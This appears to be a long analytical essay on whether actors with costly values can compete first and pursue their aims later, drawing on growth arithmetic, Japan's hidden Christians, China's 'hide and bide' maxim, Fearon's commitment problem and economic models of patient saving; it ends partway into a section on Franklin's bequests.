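# Postponing one's aims in order to compete: whether actors with costly values can win first and pursue their values later

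## What it means to postpone one's aims in a competition

In a 2012 thought experiment, two civilisations start settling an empty universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread as fast as it can. The first seems certain to lose if it creates happy lives along the way, because its rival will use equivalent resources to build more ships. But it could keep pace by spreading exactly as its rival does and creating happy lives only once there is nothing left to claim.

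Deferral means competing now like a pure competitor, an actor that spends on nothing except winning, and spending on one's own aims only later. It also happens in ordinary life. A lawyer who concentrates on her career and puts off her other interests until she is fifty-five is deferring, and so is a government that puts off its welfare programme until it has won the war. Both care about something other than winning, and hope to win first and act on it afterwards.

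The problem arises only for costly values, meaning values whose pursuit during a rivalry lowers the holder's growth, strength or chance of survival. Many values are costly in this sense. Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, begins with developers of artificial intelligence who cut corners on safety because they are racing one another, then generalises to any trade-off between "anything of value and competitive advantage". He gives sustainability, privacy, equality and the decentralised development of technology as examples of what global economic competition may already be eroding. Whether a value is costly depends on the rivalry as much as on the value. A shopkeeper who closes one day a week for religious reasons loses trade to a neighbour who opens all seven days, but loses almost none in a town where every shop closes on the same day.

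An actor that postpones its aims also needs to reach a secure position, in which spending on those aims no longer risks losing its resources to rivals. Being ahead is not enough, because rivals can still overtake an actor that stops competing too early. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes three arrangements that could lift competitive pressure from humanity as a whole: a world government that bans practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants, coordination between many powers strong enough to do the same, or a defensive advantage so large that local authorities can ignore what their rivals are doing. Any of these might also give a single waiting actor a secure position, though less certainly, since a world government controlled by someone else could either protect the actor's property or confiscate it.

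### Three sources of disadvantage

The most obvious cost of a value is the money its holder spends on it. Money spent on a cathedral, a pension or a month at the seaside is not available for factories or arms.

A value can also rule out certain means. A company that will not bribe officials may lose a contract to one that will, even if it spends nothing on being honest. Or a value may give its holder something fragile to protect. A state that cares about its civilians has to build shelters and intercept missiles when millions of them live within range of enemy rockets, and its enemy can extract concessions by threatening them. An opponent that does not care about its own civilians has neither problem.

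Postponing one's aims directly removes only the disadvantage of spending resources on them. Commanders who refuse to shell hospitals cannot postpone that refusal until after they win, because shelling a hospital now breaks the rule even if they resolve to respect hospitals later. Someone who treats the rule as a goal of minimizing the number of hospitals shelled over all time could see shelling one today as a way to prevent more shelling later. But most people who hold such rules seem to treat them as prohibitions, which don't allow that reasoning.

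Aims that concern fragile things are hard to postpone for a different reason, which is that those things may not survive the delay. If the state skimps on the shelters and its civilians die, it cannot protect them after the war. Sometimes the passage of time is enough. A parent who puts off spending time with a small child until the business is safe will find that the child has grown up. An aim is better suited to deferral when its object can exist later just as well as now, as a cathedral can, than when it concerns particular people who are alive today.

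Deferral may still help indirectly with these other burdens. An actor that has saved its money can afford more shelters and can better absorb the loss of a contract it refused to win by bribery. The sorting is also less tidy in practice. A firm that pays its workers more than the market requires might be spending on an aim, their welfare, and could then in principle stop and make it up to them later. But it might instead be refusing a means, exploitation, and then it could not stop now and compensate them later.

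### What early spending costs

Suppose two actors start with equal wealth, *W*, and both earn returns of 5% a year. One reinvests everything. The other spends 1% of its wealth each year on its aims, so its wealth grows at 4%. If growth is continuous, the first has *W*e^(0.05t) after *t* years and the second has *W*e^(0.04t). The second actor's wealth is then e^(-0.01t) times the first's.

That ratio halves about every 69 years (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.01). The table follows it through a millennium.

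| Years | Spender's wealth relative to its rival's | Spender's share of their combined wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 69 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 200 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 1 to 148 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 to about 22,000 | 0.005% |

The 5% return does not affect this result. If both actors earned 2% or 20%, the spender would fall behind at the same relative rate, because only the difference between their growth rates matters. Spending a little each year is therefore dangerous in a long contest but trivial in a short one. After ten years the spender still has about 90% of what its rival has, and if it had spent only 0.1% a year, its relative position would take nearly 700 years to halve.

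The spender's wealth also keeps growing. It doubles about every 17 years, so by the end of the millennium it has multiplied by an eighteen-digit factor. If nobody can take this fortune away, and the spender wants an absolute quantity of something, such as happy lives or cathedrals, then falling behind does it little harm. Falling behind matters when relative size decides something, such as who wins a war, who outbids whom for land, or whose preferences set the course of the world.

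If the actor with aims defers them and reinvests everything, both actors grow at 5% and the ratio of their sizes stays at one. But if it begins to spend its 1% in year 1,000, while the contest continues on the same terms, the ratio starts to fall at the same pace as before. After 69 years, the actor is half its rival's size. Deferral therefore only delays the decline unless the actor reaches a secure position before it starts to spend.

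The calculation assumes that both actors earn the same return whatever their size, that neither can attack the other, and that growth continues without limit. Dropping either of the first two assumptions tends to hurt the spender, because a richer rival may find better investments or may seize what it wants instead of waiting for its wealth to compound. Dropping the third helps the spender, because the gap stops widening once growth ends.

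A more awkward problem is that costly practices are widespread in the modern world and tend to last. Assadi points to the many countries that restrict civilian nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and looser rules would probably make these countries more competitive. Political constitutions and features of world religions have also endured without any obvious competitive merit. Assadi gives two reasons not to rely on this evidence. First, wealth per head is currently far above subsistence, which leaves room for costly preferences. But if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could use up the surplus. Second, technology has changed so fast that selection has not had time to take full effect at any one level of technology. Both reasons are speculative, and the second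 depends on technological change slowing down at some point, but they show why a few prosperous centuries are weak evidence about a competition that lasts for thousands of years.

### Giving up, compromising and deceiving

An actor that has postponed its aim and one that has abandoned it behave identically while the competition lasts, because both put everything into winning. They differ in what they would do once their position was secure, and an outsider can't easily check that in advance. The actor itself may not know much better. A lawyer of forty-five may sincerely believe that she will leave work at fifty-five to pursue what she cares about, but some of her colleagues believed the same and are still working at sixty.

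Compromise means accepting less of what one wants in exchange for something from the other side. It requires the other side's agreement and normally settles the matter. Deferral requires nobody's consent, lets the competition continue, and delays the aim without reducing it. Assadi draws a similar distinction. The paper is about what Assadi calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi expressly excludes a future that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied because the main powers bargained their way to it, since those powers did choose it.

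Deferral also does not imply deception, because it concerns when an actor spends, not what others believe about the actor. A foundation that announces it will invest for a century and then give everything away defers openly. So does a government that suspends elections in wartime and announces the date on which they will resume. An actor can also defer secretly, which may change how its rivals treat it, but the arithmetic of deferral is the same either way.

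### Wasteful rivalry and built-in disadvantage

People who worry that competition destroys what they care about often have two different troubles in mind, and the remedies differ.

If both shopkeepers want a day of rest but each opens on the seventh day for fear of the other, both end up tired, and the town buys no more bread than it did in six days. This is negative-sum competition, which is rivalry that leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. A law requiring both to close, or an agreement each can trust, solves the problem. An agreement would also help the two investors. If both agree to spend 1% a year on their aims, the ratio of their wealth stays at one, as it would if both deferred, and each gets some of what it wants in the meantime.

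Now suppose that the neighbour has no use for rest and wants only to sell bread. A closing law would only make this neighbour worse off. No agreement to slow down would benefit both, unless it included paying the neighbour to close, which is itself a cost. The disadvantage comes from the difference in what the two want. In the investors' case, a rival whose only aim is growth has no reason to agree that each should spend 1%, because it has nothing to spend the money on.

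Negative-sum competition is the more hopeful of these because everyone involved would like it to stop, but it can still last a very long time. Dafoe accepts that global institutions could in principle govern such losses, but lists several obstacles: complexity, uncertainty, fast-moving technology, asymmetric interests, friction in bargaining and, above all, rivalry between great powers. Assadi describes the rise of farming as a case where no agreement was possible. Farmers drew more food from the same land than foragers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died, or took up farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have refused the change if given the choice, but Stone Age societies could not coordinate across the globe. Assadi presents this as a plausible reading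 of the evidence, which archaeologists may yet revise.

Deferral is a possible response to both problems, because an actor can match a rival without the rival's agreement. If the rival has aims of its own, a deal would be better than deferral, since when both sides defer, neither gets to pursue its aims in the meantime. If the rival wants only to grow, there may be no deal to make, and the actor then has to rely much more on deferral.

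### What deferral depends on

Whether deferral works depends first on whether an actor with other aims can fully match its rivals. The deferring actor stays level with a pure competitor only if it earns the same return, and small shortfalls add up over long periods. A shortfall of 0.01% a year would reduce its relative position by about a tenth over a thousand years, which most actors could accept, but a shortfall of 0.5% a year would leave it with less than a hundredth of that position. Such a shortfall is most likely to come from refusals and fragile dependants, which deferral does not directly remove.

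The aims may also not survive being postponed. A forager band that took up farming to hold its valley, intending to go back when the pressure eased, would have had to pass that intention down through generations that had only ever farmed. Value drift, a change in an actor's aims over time that the actor would not have endorsed beforehand, could make the strategy pointless even if every other part of it succeeded. Assadi raises the same worry about whole civilisations, that competition may change what the actors value before any of them gets the chance to choose the future.

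Real rivals watch their competitors and draw conclusions. A rival that learns what a competitor intends to do with its eventual strength might offer terms, or might attack while the two are still equally strong. The arithmetic leaves out these responses because it treats the rival as a sum of money that grows at 5%.

Technological upheavals have repeatedly changed which practices bring an advantage, and each one can change the terms of a competition. Assadi suggests that if technology eventually stops advancing, the practices that are advantageous at that point could remain so indefinitely. An actor still postponing its aims until its position is secure would then have no date on which to stop waiting.

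## Hidden believers and rising states: human cases of waiting

Two historical cases offer evidence on whether waiting works, though neither is a clear example of deferral. Japan's Christians hid their religion for about two and a half centuries, so their history helps show whether an aim can survive many generations that cannot act on it openly. China kept a low profile abroad after 1989 while its economy grew, which provides evidence on how other states treat a rising power they suspect of waiting.

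### Japan's hidden Christians

Catholic missionaries arrived in Japan in 1549. Nosco (1993), in *Secrecy and the Transmission of Tradition*, estimates that Japan had about 300,000 Christians at the peak, perhaps 2% of the population. The Tokugawa military government, which ruled until 1868, banned the religion in 1614. It killed thousands of believers, made everyone register with a Buddhist temple, and ordered people to tread on Christian images to expose believers who refused. As many as 150,000 Christians went underground.

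The last ordained priest in the country probably died in 1644, so believers had to manage without clergy for more than two hundred years. They were well prepared. The mission had never had more than about 144 priests and other clerics, and it had trained laymen to teach, to conduct funerals and, in emergencies, to baptise. Lay associations already met in private homes. The underground communities kept these habits and gave their leaders overlapping duties, so that as little as possible would be lost if one died before training a successor. The government had grouped households in fives and made each group answer for its members' conduct, but where enough Christians lived close together, they filled whole groups themselves.

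Japan's hidden Christians had no technical means of fixing their beliefs in place, so they relied on memory and a few concealed manuscripts. One manuscript explained how to obtain forgiveness through repentance without a priest to hear confession. Believers recited it after attending a Buddhist funeral or treading on a Christian image. This gave them a way to repair the damage that conforming did to their religion, which may be one reason they could conform for so long.

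Some of what the hidden Christians passed on survived very well. In 1865 a woman from Urakami, a village near Nagasaki, told a French priest that her people celebrated the birth of Jesus on the twenty-fifth day of the "month of frost" and were now in the season of sorrow. The priest's own church was seventeen days into Lent. Two communities that had no contact with each other both preserved the Lord's Prayer, which their ancestors had learned in Japanese, almost word for word. Prayers learned in Latin changed more. The Ave Maria became a string of syllables that the people reciting it didn't understand, though a listener who knows the Latin can still follow it. In one prayer the word for the Eucharist turned into a similar-sounding phrase meaning "eight days seven nights". The story of Noah also changed. In the version told around Nagasaki, God warns that a flood will come when the eyes of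 the temple's guardian dogs turn red, children paint them red as a prank, and the hero escapes with his six children in a dugout canoe.

Historians disagree about how much of the faith survived. Harrington (1980), in *The Kakure Kirishitan and Their Place in Japan's Religious Tradition*, found that on Ikitsuki, an island off Kyushu, the outward forms of practice had lasted but most of the doctrine had gone. Believers there misunderstood or lacked the Trinity, the single creator and the meaning of the crucifixion. A bundle of ropes that their ancestors had used to whip themselves in penance had become a tool for driving out illness. The French missionaries, however, reported in the 1860s that many of the believers they met around Nagasaki had a sound grasp of the Trinity and the commandments. Nakazono Shigeo, who runs a museum on Ikitsuki, argues in *The Hidden Christians of Ikitsukishima*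 that people handed everything down as they had received it, because without missionaries nobody knew what to change or how. He adds that prayers exist to carry a person's feelings to God, and that the original words matter more for this than an understanding of doctrine.

The right baseline for measuring the change is also unclear. Many of the first converts had received little instruction, so their descendants may have faithfully preserved a misunderstanding. The Catholic Church also changed between 1614 and 1865. Believers on Ikitsuki still sing a hymn whose words and tune match a score printed in Spain in 1553, while the prayers of ordinary Japanese Catholics have changed a great deal since then.

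Harrington's finding is the more worrying one for an actor that is postponing its aims. People can copy a ritual or a habit of saving exactly, even after they have forgotten what it is for. Suppose a family saves for ten generations to build a cathedral, but the tenth generation remembers only that the family saves. That generation will keep saving as faithfully as the others did and will not build the cathedral.

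### Coming out of hiding

On 17 March 1865, twelve to fifteen people from Urakami followed Father Bernard Petitjean into his new church in Nagasaki, and three of the women whispered to him that their hearts were the same as his. Over the following months, some 1,300 people from Urakami introduced themselves to the missionaries, as did about as many from nearby mountain communities.

The ban was still in force when the Urakami villagers grew bolder and began to refuse Buddhist funerals, and the authorities responded with a new persecution. According to MLIT, the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism, the government exiled 3,394 of them. It scattered them across twenty domains in western Japan, where officials pressed them to convert to Shinto. The prohibition ended only in 1873, mainly because Western governments protested. The villagers had acted on their aims about eight years before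 their position was secure, and it became secure through foreign pressure that they had not caused and could hardly have planned for.

Many hidden Christians then declined to rejoin the Catholic Church. Scholars usually call them Kakure Kirishitan ("hidden Christians") to distinguish them from those who returned. The figures conflict. Nosco thinks that probably no more than half rejoined, and Harrington counts about 35,000 who refused. MLIT's *Kakure Kirishitan* says that most returned, and another MLIT text estimates that only about 30,000 people had kept the faith in secret, which is fewer than Harrington's count of those who refused. If Harrington and Nosco are both right, there were at most about 70,000 hidden Christians when the ban ended, less than half of the largest estimate for those who first went underground. Nobody knows how much of that loss came from executions and how much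 from families who gave up or forgot the faith.

Their reasons for staying away had a lot to do with the wait itself. *The Experiences of Christians During the Underground Years and Thereafter* (Nosco, 2007) cites three reasons given by the historian Kataoka Yakichi. People did not recognise the French missionaries as heirs of the priests who had taught their ancestors. Community leaders had needed great authority to keep a secret for so long, and they were unwilling to give it up. And generations of shared danger had bound members so closely that everyone else was an outsider. Many also kept the Buddhist and Shinto altars that had once been part of the disguise. By the mid-twentieth century, some members admitted that they were not sure why their ancestors had gone into hiding.

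People can come to have a stake in the arrangements that get a group through a long wait, which is a serious difficulty for deferral. The leaders who organised the hidden Christians' waiting had something to lose when it ended. On Ikitsuki almost nobody returned to the Church, and in 1954 just under 90% of the island's 11,000 residents still held to the old practice. Fewer than 200 do now, and there has been no baptism there for nearly three decades. But the separation isn't always final. Japan Past & Present's *Japan's Hidden Christians* includes interviews with people on the Gotō Islands whose ancestors stayed apart from the Church and who have recently become Catholics.

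The comparison with deferral is weak in several places. These villagers were not competing with the government and did not hide in order to grow stronger. They also only partly postponed their aims, since they kept baptising and praying in secret throughout, which probably did much to keep the religion alive. An actor that spent nothing on its aims for centuries would have no such practice to preserve them. The evidence is also biased towards communities that lasted long enough to be found.

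The pressure was not constant either. Nosco finds no persecution of Christians between 1698 and 1789, and he doubts that officials were as ignorant as they appeared. In 1805, after peasants on the islands of Amakusa killed a cow and offered its meat at a Buddhist altar, the authorities "discovered" some 5,200 Christians in four villages that they were supposed to be watching closely. These people paid their taxes and caused no trouble, and an official who exposed them would have had to explain why nobody had noticed before. By that time the government seems to have cared mainly about outward compliance. A rival that wanted to know its competitor's real values might be much harder to satisfy.

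### How public silence changes private belief

The economist Timur Kuran's theory helps explain why people conform for so long and why they sometimes stop all at once. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) distinguishes the preference a person would express without social pressure from the one they convey to others. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes the definition of preference falsification: "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". People who falsify their preferences gain approval or safety, but they feel the discomfort of lying and publicly support something they dislike.

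Speaking openly becomes less risky as more people do it, so each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak out before he or she will. Suppose ten villagers all secretly oppose their ruler. The first will protest even if nobody else does, the second will protest once one other person has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. The first villager's protest then leads all the others to join. But if the second villager were slightly more timid and also waited for two others, nobody would join the first.

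An observer could not tell these two villages apart beforehand, because everyone in both is silent. Kuran uses this reasoning to explain why revolutions are so hard to predict, a subject he discussed in an interview with Persuasion. The philosopher Lomasky, reviewing the book, singles out its treatment of the abrupt collapse of communist regimes in Eastern Europe. The events around Nagasaki in 1865 look a little like such a cascade, because a dozen people came forward and thousands followed, although the arrival of a church may explain most of it.

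Kuran's account of long-run effects matters more for deferral. People form their private opinions partly from what they hear others say. If everyone who objects to a practice keeps quiet, children grow up without hearing the objections. The first generation lies knowingly, the second may half believe what it says, and later ones may have no private objection left to hide. Kuran applies this to the persistence of the Indian caste system over many centuries.

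The hidden Christians partly escaped this because they hid from the state but not from one another. Inside the village, people taught the prayers, argued about the calendar and trained successors. Kuran's theory suggests that the danger is greatest for someone who hides an aim alone, or who keeps it even from the children meant to inherit it. It also gives a reason, apart from honesty, to defer an aim openly rather than secretly. A foundation that announces what it is saving for can keep explaining its purpose to its staff, and outsiders can complain when it seems to have forgotten.

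### Deng Xiaoping's maxim

However, being open about a plan also lets rivals hear it. The best-known modern example of a state suspected of waiting is China under Deng Xiaoping, its leading politician from the late 1970s until the early 1990s.

English speakers usually know Deng Xiaoping's maxim as "hide your capabilities and bide your time". The four-character Chinese phrase, *taoguang yanghui*, means roughly to sheathe one's light and nurture obscurity, and refers to neither time nor capabilities. In September 1989, a few months after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, Deng advised senior officials to observe events calmly, hold their ground and respond with composure. According to the official chronology of his life, he used the phrase itself in April 1992, when he said that China would need to work in this way for some years before it could become a major political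 force and carry more weight in the world. Later officials and commentators combined these and other remarks into a single list of instructions, including never claiming leadership and getting some things done.

Rush Doshi, an American scholar who later worked on China policy at the White House, reads the maxim as part of a plan to wait. In *The Long Game* (2021) he argues that the Tiananmen crisis, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse convinced Chinese leaders that the United States was now their main threat. While China was weak, they quietly worked to blunt American power over it. After the 2008 financial crisis they judged that the gap in power had narrowed, and they began to build a regional order of their own. Doshi's best evidence is that party leaders tied the maxim to China's strength relative to other powers. Restraint that depends on weakness should loosen as the weakness passes,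 and in 2009 President Hu Jintao did revise the maxim, telling diplomats that China should "actively" get things done.

Others read the phrase as ordinary caution. Michael Swaine, another American specialist on China, wrote in 2010 that Western readers often misunderstood it as a plan to lie low until China could challenge the United States. He argued that most Chinese took it as advice to stay modest in diplomacy and avoid commitments and quarrels that would distract from development at home. Dai Bingguo, then China's most senior foreign policy official, rejected the idea of a hidden plot in an essay that year and said the phrase meant humility and a refusal to seek leadership. He would presumably have denied a plot even if there had been one. But a poor country that had just lost most of its foreign friends had good reasons to avoid attention and conflict, whether or not it had plans for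 when it became rich.

The two readings predict nearly the same behaviour while the country is weak. Their predictions differ only later, and even then they overlap, because a state with no long-term plan may also become more ambitious as it gets stronger. Doshi cites many party texts to support the plan-to-wait reading, but their wording could describe either prudence or preparation. That reading fits the link to relative power better, though Deng himself may have had no definite idea of what the waiting was for.

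Foreign governments responded gradually. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and traded heavily with it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon quoted Deng's maxim in its annual reports on the Chinese military as grounds for suspicion. In its 2017 national security strategy, the United States named China as a rival that wanted to displace it in the Indo-Pacific, and in October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Two months later, Japan announced that it would raise its security spending to 2% of national income. These governments were responding more to China's actions than to Deng's words, but the maxim let suspicious readers reinterpret the quiet years as preparation.

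China is an imperfect example of deferral for another reason. While it waited, it spent heavily on raising its people's living standards, which was one of its leaders' aims as well as a source of strength. Nobody outside the leadership knows what aims it postponed, if any, so the case is better evidence about how rivals react than about whether waiting succeeds.

### Why a rival might attack early

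War destroys things that both sides want, so there should normally be a division of the prize that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises because an actor cannot bind its future, stronger self to a promise made today. If a state is growing stronger, its rival may prefer to fight now, even when the rising state sincerely offers generous terms. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that the same mechanism underlies several causes of war that seem different, and that it depends on large and rapid shifts in power.

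In a simple example, two states dispute a prize, such as a province, that is worth 1 per period to whoever holds it. One state is declining, and its probability of winning a war falls from 0.7 today to 0.3 from the next period onwards. A war imposes a one-time loss of 0.1 on each side, and the winner keeps the prize for all remaining periods.

Suppose first that there are two periods. If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it keeps the peace, it can receive at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the rising state could get 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 by fighting, so it will concede at most 0.4. The best possible peace therefore gives the declining state 1.4, slightly more than war.

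With eleven periods, war now is worth 0.7 × 11 − 0.1 = 7.6. Peace again brings at most 1 in the first period. Ten periods then remain, and the rising state could get 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 = 6.9 by fighting for them, so it will concede at most 3.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 3.1 = 4.1, which is less than war.

| Periods | Declining state's best peace | Its expected value from war now |
|---|---|---|
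| 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 4.1 | 7.6 |

A better bargain exists in the long contest. The rising state expects only 0.3 × 11 − 0.1 = 3.2 from a war today, so both sides would gain if the declining state received, say, 7.7 of the total of 11. But at least 6.7 of that would have to come after the first period, when the rising state would be strong enough to keep most of it. The declining state knows that the rising state might make the promise in good faith and still break it later.

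The result depends on the shift being sudden and the cost of war being low. If the declining state's chance of victory fell from 0.7 to 0.3 in ten equal steps, the best peace over eleven periods would be worth about 7.7, just enough to beat war. If the shift were sudden but war cost each side 2 instead of 0.1, the declining state would get 5.7 from war and up to 6 from peace. Nuclear weapons raise the cost of war enormously, and this is probably a large part of why nobody attacked China while it was weak, along with the profits from trading with it. But over twenty-one periods, even a cost of 2 no longer prevents war, because the declining state would get 12.7 from war and at most 9 from peace.

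The rising state in this example only has to become stronger and bargain accordingly. It doesn't need to have unusual aims or conceal anything. Deferral only keeps an actor level with its rivals, so the danger comes from the secure position that the actor is waiting for. Once secure, it no longer needs to accommodate anyone, and its rivals may quickly lose most of their bargaining power. How much this frightens them depends on what the actor wants. If it plans to retire and build cathedrals on its own land, they may have little to fear, much as Japanese officials in the 1700s had little to fear from taxpayers who prayed in private. If it wants resources that they also want, they have a reason to act while they still can.

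A long time horizon makes the problem worse. Deferral is most attractive when the secure position will last very long, because the sacrifice is then short compared with the gain. But a rival that expects to be shut out of that future has just as much at stake, and the example shows that it will accept worse odds and greater losses to avoid exclusion. The longer the stakes last, the more willing rivals should be to strike early at an actor they expect to change course.

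## Why patient actors accumulate wealth: the economics from 1928 to the present

Where the law protects property and nobody can attack a competitor before it grows strong, putting off consumption also makes an actor richer than those that don't wait. Economists have studied this effect for almost a century, and they can prove that under certain conditions the most patient actors end up owning nearly everything.

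### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

The idea goes back to the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he mainly asked how much of its income a nation should save. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyment less than earlier enjoyment. Under his rule for a nation that values them equally, a family with £500 a year, for example, should save about £300. On the last two pages, he asked how families that do discount the future, each at its own constant rate, would come to divide a country's wealth.

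Suppose savings earn 4% a year. A family that discounts future enjoyment at 3% gains by saving, because the return more than makes up for the delay, so its capital and consumption both grow. A family that discounts at 5% prefers to spend now, so it runs down its capital and then borrows. Ramsey concluded that society would settle into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss he meant the greatest enjoyment that money can provide, which he assumed a finite income could buy. He described this final state but did not prove that an economy would reach it.

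Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in 1980. In his model, households live forever, have fixed but different discount rates, cannot borrow against future wages, and always want to consume more. As the patient households save, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls. The return stops falling when it equals the discount rate of the most patient household, say 3%, and at that return nobody else wants to hold any capital. In this steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

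Becker's steady state is also a natural point for the patient household to stop waiting. Once the return has fallen to 3%, the household has no reason to save more, so it spends its whole income and leaves its capital intact. Nobody overtakes it, because everyone else is less patient. This is a simple example of a secure position, but it is secure only because nobody in the model can steal and no household wants wealth for its own sake.

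### Markets as a filter

Other economists asked which kinds of behaviour survive in a market. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that markets favour profitable firms even if the firms don't understand profit, because those that lose money disappear. Milton Friedman used a similar argument in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. This argument became known as the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, point out that Alchian claimed less than Friedman did. A market can select only among behaviours that already exist in it, so, in Alchian's words, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf".

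A firm's survival can also conflict with its owners' interests. In 1999 Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner modelled firms that maximise the value of the dividends they pay out. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and gives the rest to its owners, so eventually a run of losses exceeds the reserve and the firm fails. Firms that hold back more have some chance of lasting indefinitely. After a long time, nearly all the firms still in business may therefore be ones that did not maximise value for their owners.

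The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves the same fraction of their wealth, an investor who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth eventually owns everything, and a rational investor with a different attitude to risk can lose out. *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) study investors who choose how much to save. Both papers assume complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. An investor's survival then depends only on how much they discount the future and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitude to risk.

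Accuracy matters because investors with different beliefs in effect bet against one another. Someone who thinks a drought is almost impossible will sell claims that pay out in a drought, and lose wealth to better-informed buyers when droughts come.

### The survival formula

The result takes a compact form for investors with logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. For two such investors, A and B, an equation in Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reduces to:

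c_A(t) / c_B(t) = k × (β_A / β_B)^t × L_A(t) / L_B(t)

Here c is consumption in period *t*, and k is a constant that depends on each investor's starting wealth. The discount factor β is the weight an investor puts on the next period relative to the present one, so a higher β means more patience. L is the probability the investor assigned in advance to the events that happened.

Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.95 and B has one of 0.96, and they hold the same beliefs and start with equal consumption. The last term is then always one. After 100 periods, A consumes (0.95/0.96)^100, or about 0.35, times as much as B. After 1,000 periods, the ratio is about 0.00003.

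An investor with logarithmic utility spends a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period, which is 5% for A and 4% for B. This one-percentage-point difference halves A's wealth relative to B's about every 66 periods. Simple compound growth gives a close figure, although here buyers and sellers determine the returns.

An investor with mistaken beliefs can still win if it is patient enough, as Blume and Easley (2006) note in *The Market Organism*, an unfinished draft. In the long run, only investors with the highest "survival index" keep a share of consumption. This index is the logarithm of β minus the relative entropy (Kullback-Leibler distance), which measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the true probabilities. Suppose A and B bet each period on a fair coin, and A knows it is fair. B's extra patience offsets an error of up to about seven percentage points, so B still wins in the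 end if it thinks heads comes up 55% of the time, but A wins if B thinks the figure is 60%.

### What the winner wants

The formula contains no term for the purpose of consumption. In these models, consumption is anything that leaves less to reinvest, so building a cathedral counts the same as buying a yacht. If two investors are equally patient and have equally accurate beliefs, their wealth grows at the same rate, whatever they plan to do with it. This is probably the best support economics offers for deferral, because it implies that an actor with unusual aims is at no disadvantage until it begins to spend on them.

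Patience depends partly on values, though. Someone who wants happy lives to exist, no matter when, has no reason to discount later ones, but someone who wants to feed people who are hungry today has a strong reason to spend now. A market that rewards patience will gradually move wealth from people with urgent aims to people whose aims can wait.

Although B is patient, it still spends 4% of its wealth each period. If a competitor spent nothing and earned the same return, B's wealth relative to that competitor's would halve about every 17 periods. Outlasting impatient investors is therefore much easier than keeping up with an actor that defers all its spending.

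The results also assume that total resources stay within fixed limits. Blume and Easley say that their conclusions may fail if resources grow too quickly. Suppose, for example, that the economy grows at 2% a year. Investor C discounts the future at 1% a year, and each 1% rise in C's consumption makes a further pound 2% less valuable to it. C will plan for its consumption to grow as fast as the economy only if it can earn a return of 1 + 2 × 2 = 5%. Investor D discounts at 2%, but each 1% rise in its consumption makes a further pound only 1% less valuable to it, so it needs a return of only 2 + 1 × 2 = 4%. At any return between 4% and 5%, D's share of the economy rises and C's falls, even though C is more patient.

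An actor's aims can therefore affect how much they save. Some aims do not lose value with scale. For example, a person might think that twice as many happy lives are twice as good. Such a person is willing to wait for any return above their discount rate, however rich they are, which is an advantage in a growing economy. By contrast, people who want a comfortable retirement have less reason to save as they get richer.

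### When patience does not pay

Real markets are incomplete. For example, nobody can buy a claim today that pays out if there is a revolution in Boston in 2250. Blume and Easley explain how an incomplete market can ruin a well-informed investor. If others are irrationally optimistic about an asset, they bid up its price. The well-informed investor sees that saving now will earn little and, given what it wants, reasonably decides to consume more today. The optimists go on saving, and in the long run the well-informed investor is ruined. An actor determined to outlast its competitors would have to keep buying at prices it knew were too high.

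Changing other assumptions alters the outcome too. The economist Jaroslav Borovicka overturns the survival results by using preferences that separate a person's attitude to risk from their willingness to shift consumption over time. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy in which newcomers keep arriving with no wealth, and find that less patient people can then keep some of the capital permanently. The economist Takashi Hayashi raises the possibility that patience is not fixed. If wealth made people less patient, a successful saver might stop waiting too early.

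Ramsey named two dangers that matter more for very long waits. He had to assume that no misfortune would sweep the savings away, and he called the chance that wars and earthquakes might do so the most serious factor he had neglected. Governments can also confiscate wealth. A fund that faces a 1% chance of total confiscation each year has only a 13% chance of lasting two centuries. Patient actors lose nothing relative to others if every fortune faces the same risk, but a large fund that appears idle is a more tempting target than the same sum spread across many households that have already spent much of their wealth.

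Ramsey also assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume what earlier ones had saved. Each family in these models acts as a single person who never dies. A real family has to pass its patience on to children, who can disregard their parents' wishes once the parents are dead. The yearly risk of losing the original aim compounds, just as the risk of confiscation does.

### Franklin's two-hundred-year bequests

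In the 1780s the French mathematician Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour wrote a parody in which a character much like Benjamin Franklin leaves money to grow for centuries and then pay for utopian projects. Franklin liked the idea. When he died in April 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia to lend at interest to young tradesmen. According to Billy Penn (2023), a Philadelphia news site, he wanted to repay a debt, because loans from two friends had started his own career as a printer.

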